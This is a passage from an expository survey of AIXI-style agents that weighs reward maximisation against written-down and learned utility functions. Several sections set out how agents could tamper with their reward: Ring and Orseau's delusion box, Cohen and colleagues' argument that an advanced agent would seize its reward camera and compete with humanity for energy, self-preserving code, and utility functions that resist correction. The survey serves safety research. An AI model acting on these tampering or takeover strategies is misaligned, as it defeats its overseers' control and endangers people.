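Errors of this size can occur. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under $\xi$ but is certain to appear in one environment. A predictor could guess at random for the 1,000 bits after this string and match $\xi$ everywhere else. This would add at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, because the string almost never appears under $\xi$. In the environment where the string always appears, those guesses would add 500 to the squared error.

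Li and Teng's results suggest a way to limit the extra error on rare but important environments. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from these environments, the extra error depends on $\eta/\lambda$ instead of their original weight. Li and Teng also think their results help explain why language models can do well on average but badly on unusual tasks, although they do not test this on any model.

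*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects neural networks to Bayesian reasoning in a different way. It considers training that penalises both errors on the data and large weights in the network. As tasks become more and more complex, the best network under this rule compresses the data almost as well as the function $f$ that minimises

$$-\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid f)+K(f).$$

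This is the single most probable function under a prior of $2^{-K(f)}$. A Bayesian mixture averages over many functions, so a network that satisfies this theorem need not reproduce the mixture's uncertainty. The result also assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

### Which designs keep a model of the world

To give one of these agents a learned goal, a designer needs a place in the agent for the learned utility function. If the agent predicts what will happen separately from how much reward it will get, the designer can change the utility function and use it to score the same predictions. The comparison here therefore depends on whether each design separates the two predictions. None of the papers above compares the designs this way, so the comparison is an inference from how each one works.

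| Design | What it predicts | Could a new utility function use its predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | A lower bound on each program's reward | No, it would need new estimates and proofs |
| AIS | Percepts | Yes |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Percepts | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Partly, since its predicted actions may fit the old goal |
| AIQI | Returns | No, it would need new return predictions |
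| Trained sequence predictors | The next symbol | Yes, but they also need a way to choose actions |

The change would be simplest in MC-AIXI-CTW, where the agent would apply the utility function to the simulated history instead of adding up the rewards in each simulated future. The context trees could stay as they are, but they only predict the bits of the next percept from recent bits and don't represent hidden parts of the world, such as the floor under a bed. The utility function would therefore have to work from the history alone. To value the state of the room directly, the agent would need a model that represents it.

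Self-AIXI could also keep its model of the environment, but it would have learned to predict its own actions from when it pursued the old goal. It would need to improve its behaviour again, one action at a time.

AIQI doesn't predict percepts. If its designer changed the utility function, the agent could recalculate the past returns from its stored history and learn from those. But it would have chosen the actions in that history for the old goal, as in Kim and Lee's example with episodes. It could undervalue a good plan just because it had rarely completed that plan before.

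## The case for maximising a reward signal

A designer who teaches through rewards can give an agent a new task without replacing its utility function. With AIXI, the designer starts rewarding something else, and the agent works out what has changed. Hutter built AIXI on this idea, which also underlies nearly all of reinforcement learning.

### One channel for every task

It is often much easier to recognise success than to say how to reach it. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by Hutter and the computer scientist Michael Cohen, traces the reinforcement learning problem to the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to assign two untested treatments to cure the most patients. An action is the choice of a treatment, and a reward is a cured patient. Thompson didn't need to know which treatment was better,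 as long as someone could tell who had recovered. Similarly, a short program can detect checkmate, although no one can explain how to play chess well in a few lines.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says that a program for choosing actions has an obvious place for a reward but none for a sentence such as "make the world better". Telling the agent what to do instead, as people often suggest, would first require a procedure that turns the sentence into choices. Chatbots do act on written instructions, but Cohen notes that ChatGPT's developers trained it partly on ratings of its text, which are also a reward signal.

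Rewards also suit an agent that has to learn new tasks as they come up. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out in the first few attempts what earns reward. A designer who wrote a separate goal for each game would have to know all the games in advance.

The last advantage, a theoretical one, is that maximising a reward signal leaves very little to choose. Hutter calls AIXI a parameter-free theory, and its rule requires only a choice of universal machine and of a lifetime or discount factor. A general utility function would add another choice, and a large one, since it has to assign a value to every possible history.

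### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal that the agent receives. If this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

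*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and work out exactly which preferences a reward can represent.

Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

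- Completeness: for any two distributions $A$ and $B$, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, likes $A$ at least as much as $C$.
- Independence: someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers a coin toss between $A$ and $C$ to the same coin toss between $B$ and $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

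Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$, and the person always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition so that the utility breaks up into rewards. Let $t$ be a single transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and let $tA$ be the result of putting $t$ in front of every history in $A$. In terms of utilities, the condition is

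$$u(tA)-u(tB)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

An extra transition at the start may shrink the difference in value between two continuations by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, but has no other effect on it. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ on its own. The equation becomes

$$u(tA)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

For a history of three transitions, this gives the discounted sum of rewards $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences have this form if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. They also provide a version of the theorem in the proof language Lean. The discount factor may vary between transitions. If it is always 1, the sum is the undiscounted total that Hutter's original AIXI maximises.

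Some reasonable goals violate the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward function cannot represent values that a person cannot compare. Someone choosing between a more just outcome and a more merciful one may have no preference without being indifferent, which violates completeness.

Goals with a strict limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while keeping the yearly risk of an accident to 2% or less. Plan A gives 1,000 trips with a risk of 1%, and plan B gives 2,000 trips with a risk of 3%. The company prefers A, because B exceeds the limit. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays in the garage all year. Plan A now gives an expected 500 trips with a risk of 0.5%, and plan B gives an expected 1,000 trips with a risk of 1.5%. Both are within the limit, so the company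 now prefers B.

The fifth condition rules out some very simple goals. Suppose a person wants the agent to press two different buttons in a row, in either order. The better second press is then whichever button the agent has not yet pressed. Changing the first press therefore reverses the preference between the two continuations, but the condition only allows that preference to shrink. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses a similar task to show that a reward depending only on the current state and action cannot express every goal.

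This last limitation is less serious for AIXI. With only the first four conditions, the reward for a transition can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history, $u(ht)-u(h)$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Calculating them requires remembering everything that has happened, which Bowling and colleagues warn may be too much for any bounded observer. But AIXI's rewards can depend on the entire past, so a person who remembers the first button can reward the agent for pressing the other one.

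### What the designer still fixes

An agent taught through rewards doesn't need a description of the goal in its program, but someone still has to supply one. The designer makes the sum of rewards the agent's objective and sets up the process that produces them. That process might be a line of code that checks for a win, a sensor, or a person with a button. The person can change their mind about what to reward, and AIXI will adapt to the new pattern.

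Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the reward is a function of what the agent itself observes. In the second, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and sends it rewards accordingly. A person who looks under the bed before rewarding the agent for tidying a room can therefore teach it a goal that it could not check with its camera.

In both cases the theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists for a goal, but it assumes that the agent receives the reward the function assigns. The main objection to reward maximisation is that a capable agent could alter the reward it receives.

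### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this possibility by adding a "delusion box" to the environment. Every observation passes through the box before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The program can replace the observation with anything the agent chooses. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

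They consider four agents that learn and plan in the same way as AIXI and differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon making observations that meet a fixed goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
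| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not even need to be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from ordinary work. If it programs the box, it can expect more than $P$ per step, since the reward will be 1 if the box is real. If it doesn't, it can expect less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that ordinary work earns the full reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box by the time that

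$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If ordinary work earns 0.5 per step, this happens at a probability of two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent has a hand-written utility function instead of a reward, but it may start using the box sooner. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If it can produce the right observations in 3 steps with the box but needs 10 steps to reach the goal without it, it will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box is real. This happens because the function depends only on observations, which is one reason to consider utility functions over states of the world.

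The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone because it can learn nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI. However, it has no interest in outcomes such as tidy rooms or cured patients, so it avoids the problem by giving up the ability to take on tasks. They describe their results as statements with supporting arguments, only some of which are proofs.

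In a second version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau look at a special case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can lose reward only by becoming the simpleton, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

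Aslanides built a playable version of the delusion box, a grid with one tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward with about $10^{16}$. Aslanides writes that going to that tile is almost by definition the most rational choice for an agent that maximises reward. In both models, though, the designer put the shortcut there, so neither shows why an agent in an ordinary workplace would look for one.

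### Why an advanced agent might take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to fill this gap in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviews arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power to control their own reward. The best-developed objection to AIXI's goal comes partly from Hutter, who invented AIXI.

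The 2022 argument starts from a setup that makes the designer's job as easy as possible. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's image, and both of these simple hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far.

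In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions that lead from here to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks that any agent needs this ability to do well at unfamiliar tasks.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for useful information. AIXI does so by definition. Cohen has designed an agent that does not, but doubts that ordinary progress would lead to one.
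3. The agent does not find the camera hypothesis vastly less plausible than the box hypothesis. A chess program probably would, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the camera hypothesis at little extra cost.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake. This fails if the agent cares only about its next few rewards.
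5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward. This might fail if the agent could only display text to a person in a sealed room, and cared only about rewards received before the person left.
6. The agent would beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent will run a test, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal was the sending of the reward itself, because the agent cannot receive a reward that bypasses its own input.

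AIXI's prior shows how weak the third assumption can be. Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, so AIXI considers it about a million times less likely. Suppose also that controlling the camera would raise the reward by 0.5 per step, and that the test requires giving up one full reward. With five steps left, the expected gain is about two millionths of a reward, so AIXI skips the test. With ten million steps left, the gain is nearly five rewards, so AIXI runs it.

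After the test, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. There is always a small risk that people, asteroids or cosmic rays will interrupt this, and the agent can always spend more energy reducing that risk. Raising its chance of permanent reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is worth any effort that has no better use. The Conversation article describes the agent building a fortress around its camera and competing with humanity for every joule of usable energy. The fifth and sixth assumptions imply that the agent would win this competition.

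Choosing rewards more carefully does not help, since the magic box was already perfect. Showing the agent some fake numbers and pressing a button that means "this one doesn't count" would not be enough either, because the agent could conclude that reward equals whatever the camera sees while no one is pressing the button. Cohen thinks, however, that many such complications might make the camera hypothesis so long that the agent ignores it, and would like researchers to study this.

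Some critics doubt that trained agents would care about reward. They argue that training uses rewards to select among behaviours, and that the selected agent need not have any concept of reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having many descendants, but most people do not organise their lives around that. Cohen answers that evolution is slow, while a training algorithm can test strategies in simulated situations that have never occurred and quickly discard the poor ones. Cohen also argues that an agent that learns new goals while operating has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what to do. It could interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them rewards.

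Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to assistance games, in which a person and an agent work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The agent receives no reward and has to infer the goal from the person's actions. Those actions still reach the agent through a recording device, so two hypotheses again fit the data. The person may have acted to get what they wanted, or so that actions of this kind would appear in the recording. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis would take over the device and feed it human-like actions for ever. Cohen grants that an agent may find this hypothesis too implausible to bother with, which makes the argument weaker here than for rewards.

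### Reward as a signal

In July 2026 Cole Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that uses variants of AIXI to study the risks of advanced AI. A commenter on the announcement argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because it treats reward as the whole goal, whereas people who train AI systems use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. On this view, Cohen and colleagues' agents predictably ignore what the designer was trying to communicate, because their mathematical problem does not require the reward to carry that information.

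The commenter then points out that companies first train a model to predict large amounts of human data, then apply reinforcement learning in separate episodes through a reward channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. Short episodes make it easier to judge whether the agent did well, and the earlier training makes it easier to predict how the agent will behave in new situations. Developers may eventually switch to another method, but the commenter expects them to do so only if it also conveys the designer's meaning.

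The commenter is also unconvinced by the extension to assistance games. The extension pairs a learner of unlimited ability with a person who communicates in the crudest possible way, and it ranks the hypotheses by AIXI's preference for short programs, although AIXI is not a solution to an assistance game. Humans also know that everything they learn about other people comes through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what other people want.

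Much of this reply is compatible with Cohen's argument. Short episodes undermine the fourth assumption, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not try to seize its reward. Earlier training on human data may undermine the third assumption, if it makes the agent strongly favour the hypothesis that people intended. The disagreement is about whether developers will stay within these limits. Longer tasks are worth more money, and they require agents that plan further ahead. The end of an episode also depends on a physical signal. Cohen points out that an agent with a one-hour episode might be able to stop the clock, so the safe length depends on how long the agent would need to do that.

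The founders of AIXI Labs believe that agents that keep learning and plan over long horizons will become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They say this claim still needs a more rigorous basis, and that they don't know how close the resemblance will get. A commenter accepts that theorists could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think popular training methods will produce such a series.

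Wyeth also takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", which does not depend on the claim about convergence. On this view, AIXI is the simplest model that contains the central problem of alignment, which is how to teach an agent to act for people without letting it corrupt the teaching. Unlike most textbook reinforcement learning, AIXI does not assume ergodicity, so it includes the irreversible mistakes that make this problem hard. The founders would prefer to study efficient algorithms that provably work in non-ergodic environments, but no one has any.

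None of this commits them to AIXI's goal. They plan to design more cautious variants, partly inspired by Cohen's work, and adapt them to agents built from language models. When another commenter worried that the research might produce dangerous reward maximisers, the team replied that they would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it.

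## The case for writing down a utility function

If the agent's percepts contained no reward, it would have no reward signal to take over. Its designer would have to write a utility function into its program. Wyeth and Hutter give Cohen's argument as a reason to study such agents. If AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it, designers need some other way to choose what the agent pursues.

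*Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post by Heinisch on the forum LessWrong, replaces AIXI's sum of rewards, $[r_t+\dots+r_m]$, with a single value for the whole history, $U(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)$. The agent's beliefs and way of planning stay the same. AIXI is the special case in which the observations include rewards and $U$ adds them up.

In Heinisch's example, Bob rewards AIXI by pushing a button. AIXI could get the reward by threatening Bob, deceiving him, or getting someone else to push the button. A utility function could give all of those histories a low value. Heinisch calls this "strictly harder" than using rewards, because the designer has to know the utility function in advance, but also safer.

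Ring and Orseau had already described a more general agent. It has a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$, a weight $w$ that says how much each future step counts, and a prior $\rho$ over environments. The value of a history is

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),$$

where $|h|$ is the length of $h$. At each step, the agent adds the weighted utility of the history so far to the best value it can expect from there. The four agents that Ring and Orseau tested with the delusion box differ only in $u$ and $w$.

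### Agents that seek knowledge

One choice of $u$ needs no teacher. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives two versions, the Square agent with utility $-\xi(h)$ and the Shannon agent with utility $-\log\xi(h)$. Both prefer histories they consider improbable. In a deterministic world, a surprising observation always rules out hypotheses, so an agent that seeks surprise also learns.

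This link fails when observations are random. Suppose each press of a left button shows the result of a new fair coin toss, while a right button always shows the same digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first press of either button halves the probability of the history, which adds one bit to the Shannon agent's utility. After that, each press of the left button adds another bit, but pressing the right button again adds nothing. The agent will therefore keep pressing the left button forever without learning anything.

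Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) solved this problem in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* with an agent called KL-KSA, which values information about which environment it is in. If all its hypotheses agree that the coin is fair, a toss has no value. The agent also avoids traps it cannot escape and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never learn to do.

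Aslanides notes that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen the prior and the class of environments. Few other goals are as easy to define from the agent's own beliefs.

### From histories to states of the world

A utility function over histories can still have the weakness that led the goal-seeking agent to use the delusion box. If the function depends on what the agent sees, false observations can give it a high value. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) compares an agent with such a function to a person who cares about their perception of their family instead of their family.

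Heinisch's function also depends on the agent's actions, so it could penalise actions that look like tampering. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replies that the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties. Mennen's alternative is to give a value to each possible world. A program $q$ and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in that world, including what the agent cannot see. The utility function therefore moves inside the sum over programs:

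$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Suppose the agent's camera shows a clean floor. Programs with three quarters of the weight describe a tidy room, and the rest describe a room with the mess under the bed. If $U$ is 1 for the tidy room and 0 for the other, this history has an expected utility of 3/4. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera would change the observations but not the room that any program describes, so the agent would gain nothing.

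In a follow-up post, *Save the princess* (2013), Heinisch proved that utilities over histories can express the same preferences. If $U_\nu$ is the utility function for environment $\nu$, the designer can set

$$U(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,U_\nu(h).$$

The 3/4 above is an average of this kind. But to write this function down, the designer would have to calculate in advance what the agent should believe after every history. That requires dividing by $\xi$, which no one can compute, so Heinisch tentatively prefers Mennen's version.

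Heinisch also proved that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which an action would build one, and have given that action no value there. This assumes that most of the problem is already solved. The post's title refers to designers who assign high values to actions that should rescue a princess, but get an agent that rescues one in a Super Mario game.

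Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a more practical design. The agent finds the single most probable model of its world, $q_0$, and calculates utility from the hidden states in that model:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states. Hibbard compares this to caring about pet dogs that are out of sight, and judges them reasonably happy from a mental model of where they are and what they are doing.

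In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a variable $s$ that is either true or false. It takes a random value every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent guesses the next value of $s$ and gets a utility of 1 for each correct guess. It sees $s$ through a sensor but can overwrite the sensor's reading with any value.

If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its average utility is

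$$\frac{1+1+1+\tfrac12}{4}=0.875.$$

If the agent always overwrites the sensor, it never sees $s$ and its average score falls to 0.5, so it doesn't delude itself. If the utility function had instead compared the agent's guess with the sensor's reading, the agent could have scored 1 at every step by overwriting the reading with its guess.

Hibbard offers two examples but no general proof. The agent values accurate observations only because they help it predict hidden states, so it would have no use for further observations in a deterministic world it already understood. Even in this example, it needs to look only once every four steps, and overwriting the sensor on the other three would neither help nor hurt it.

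### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a rigorous treatment of utility functions over histories. They had to handle the programs in AIXI's mixture that at some point run forever without printing another percept, and so predict only a finite history. These programs are mostly not a problem for an agent that adds up rewards, because it can count what it has received so far. But a utility function defined on complete histories assigns no value to an incomplete one.

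The probability that goes missing after a history $x$ is the semimeasure loss,

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_y\nu(xy),$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next steps. If $x$ has a probability of 0.5 and its only two continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1. Designers have to decide what this 0.1 means before they can calculate an expected utility.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1, as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this loss exactly as it would the probability of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. No one wrote this 0 into the agent, but it affects what the agent does: an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are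 positive and seeks it if they are all negative.

They also show that AIXI grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives, regardless of the real danger. Each new percept is evidence against the hypotheses that gave AIXI a high chance of dying. AIXI may still believe that actions it has not taken would kill it.

Wyeth disputes the death interpretation in an earlier post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. Histories tend to end at points that a short program can describe, and many such points have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed and still expect more percepts, such as an endless series of blank images. Wyeth prefers to say that the program has stopped making predictions, so the missing probability represents ignorance.

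On this view, the agent's beliefs correspond to a credal set, a set of probability distributions. It contains every distribution that can result from dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. In the example, the missing 0.1 could go to any futures that begin with $x$.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives:

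$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp.$$

$\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set. One calculates the integral by moving the missing probability after each fragment to the worst way the fragment could continue, then taking an ordinary average. In Wyeth's post, an imaginary opponent called Murphy places this missing probability. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also plan for the worst case.

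If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The Choquet integral of the total discounted reward then equals AIXI's usual value, so the two interpretations give the same result. They differ when 0 is not a possible reward.

### The perilous environment

The difference matters in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the earlier example in which a safe action gives 1 and a risky one gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time instead. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so a policy that always takes the safe action is worth

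$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\cdot 1=1.$$

A policy that always takes the risky action receives its reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ times in a row, which has a probability of $2^{-t}$. It is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac23,$$

so an agent that interprets the loss as death plays safe.

An agent that interprets the loss as ignorance chooses the risky policy instead. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. On average, one third of the total weight falls on steps before the predictions stop and two thirds on steps after. The risky policy is therefore worth $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot1=\tfrac43$, which is more than the safe policy is worth.

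A third option is normalisation, which ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The risky action then seems certain to give 2. The table also shows what happens when the designer subtracts 3 from every reward.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
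| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Ignorance, normalised | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward should not change which policy is better, but under the death interpretation it can, because the implicit reward for being dead stays at 0 while all the others fall. A designer who accepts this interpretation should therefore choose the utility of death deliberately.

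Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that an agent should plan for the worst case. Wyeth writes in a post that there is no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism. But a commenter argues that an agent should expect matters it knows nothing about to go worse than those it controls, because it cannot steer them towards good outcomes.

### When a best policy exists

Some utility functions have no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1-1/t$. The reward is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Pressing one step later always gives a larger reward, but an agent that never presses gets nothing.

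Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button violates this condition, because waiting forever is worth 0 even though it looks the same as pressing at step one million for the first 999,999 steps. A discounted sum of bounded rewards satisfies the condition. A best policy always exists when the condition holds. Mennen's post has a very similar example and condition. For utility functions that don't meet the condition, Mennen suggests that the agent start by picking a policy whose value is within a tiny margin of the best achievable, then follow it forever.

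Continuity also keeps utility within finite limits, since the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. De Blanc's 2009 paper shows that if a computable utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Longer programs get smaller weights, but some of them describe worlds whose utility grows faster than the weights shrink. Infinitely many programs each add at least 1 to the expected utility, and infinitely many others each subtract at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

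The Choquet integral has an advantage in computability. If an algorithm can approximate a continuous utility function from below, another can approximate the best achievable Choquet value from below, although this does not make the agent itself computable. Under the death interpretation, such an approximation may not exist if the designer chooses the utilities of finite histories freely. The probability that a history ends at a given point is a difference between two quantities, and as an algorithm approximates both from below, their difference can rise or fall.

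None of this determines which utility function to choose. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth doubts that a utility function that is both safe and useful is easy to write down.

### Describing things in a model that does not exist yet

A utility function over states of the world has to refer to something in the agent's model, but the designer writes the function before the agent has learned that model. Hibbard's solution is to write a description that the agent later matches to its model. For instance, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description would include a name, an address and photographs to help the agent find him.

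The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the approach cannot work in a completely unknown world, but argues that designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match.

A model can also predict well without containing what the designer cares about. Wyeth points out in a post on semimeasures that a program in AIXI's mixture may compute only what the agent will perceive. Such a program could predict every camera image of a room without representing the floor under the bed until the camera points there. Until then, Mennen's function could not count any mess under the bed.

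A commenter on *Save the princess* adds that the real world may be too complex for any of the agent's programs to simulate. The agent would then have to use approximations, which it would select for how well they predict its percepts. Approximations that predict percepts well might still get the utilities wrong.

Hibbard's short reply to critics, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says that an agent with an inaccurate model has more basic problems: someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a good reason to want accurate models, but it does not help a designer who cannot tell which part of an accurate model represents John Smith.

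### When the model changes

Even a utility function that matches the agent's current model may stop making sense when the agent finds a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the function may no longer refer to anything.

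AIXI avoids such crises because the set of possible percepts never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and rewards are only a proxy for it.

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. A map $\phi$ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes the other way. A computer chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as using the new model directly.

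De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five positions. The best result from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle position was about equally likely to correspond to the old second or third. The translated function gave the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other position 0.

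The result would be less clear for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the method would give the new middle position a utility of about one half, and the designer may never have considered whether that was right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

Mennen's function already gives a value to every program, so it needs no translation. But this means the designer has to settle every possible crisis before switching the agent on.

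### Aims that are hard to state

All these methods assume that the designer can say exactly what they want in at least one model. Ring and Orseau give an example of how easily this fails. A robot is made to value moving forward and avoiding obstacles, to encourage it to explore, but it soon learns that it can do both by driving in circles. "Tidy" is harder to define. If the utility function measures only whether the floor is clear, an agent can get the highest score by throwing away everything on the floor, including the owner's passport.

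Someone who gives rewards faces the same problem but can judge each result as it comes, while someone who writes a utility function has to anticipate the cases.

The agent will not correct the author's mistakes in its utility function either. Hibbard proves that an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that its environment cannot read or alter. It judges any new function by the old one, so correcting a mistake would not look like an improvement.

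Programmers might want to correct the function themselves. Heinisch considers three agents that know their utility function will change:

- One judges the whole future by its present function. It makes plans that it will later abandon, because by then it will have a different function.
- Another judges each future step by the function it will have at that step. It would accept a new function that gives everything the highest possible score, even at the price of repeating a single action forever, if the later gain outweighed the immediate loss.
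- The last judges everything by its final function, and would always accept this offer.

Heinisch prefers the second agent but invites readers to find its flaws. All three agents treat receiving a new utility function as a future event, and none takes a programmer's correction as evidence that the old function was wrong.

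## The case for learning the utility function

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed a value learner, an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is right and revises its beliefs as its history grows. Such an agent treats a programmer's correction as evidence about what its goal should have been.

Dewey begins with an objection to reward similar to the one Cohen later made. Reinforcement learning can only define agents that maximise expected reward, so a capable agent will do useful work only as long as doing so is the best way to get rewards.

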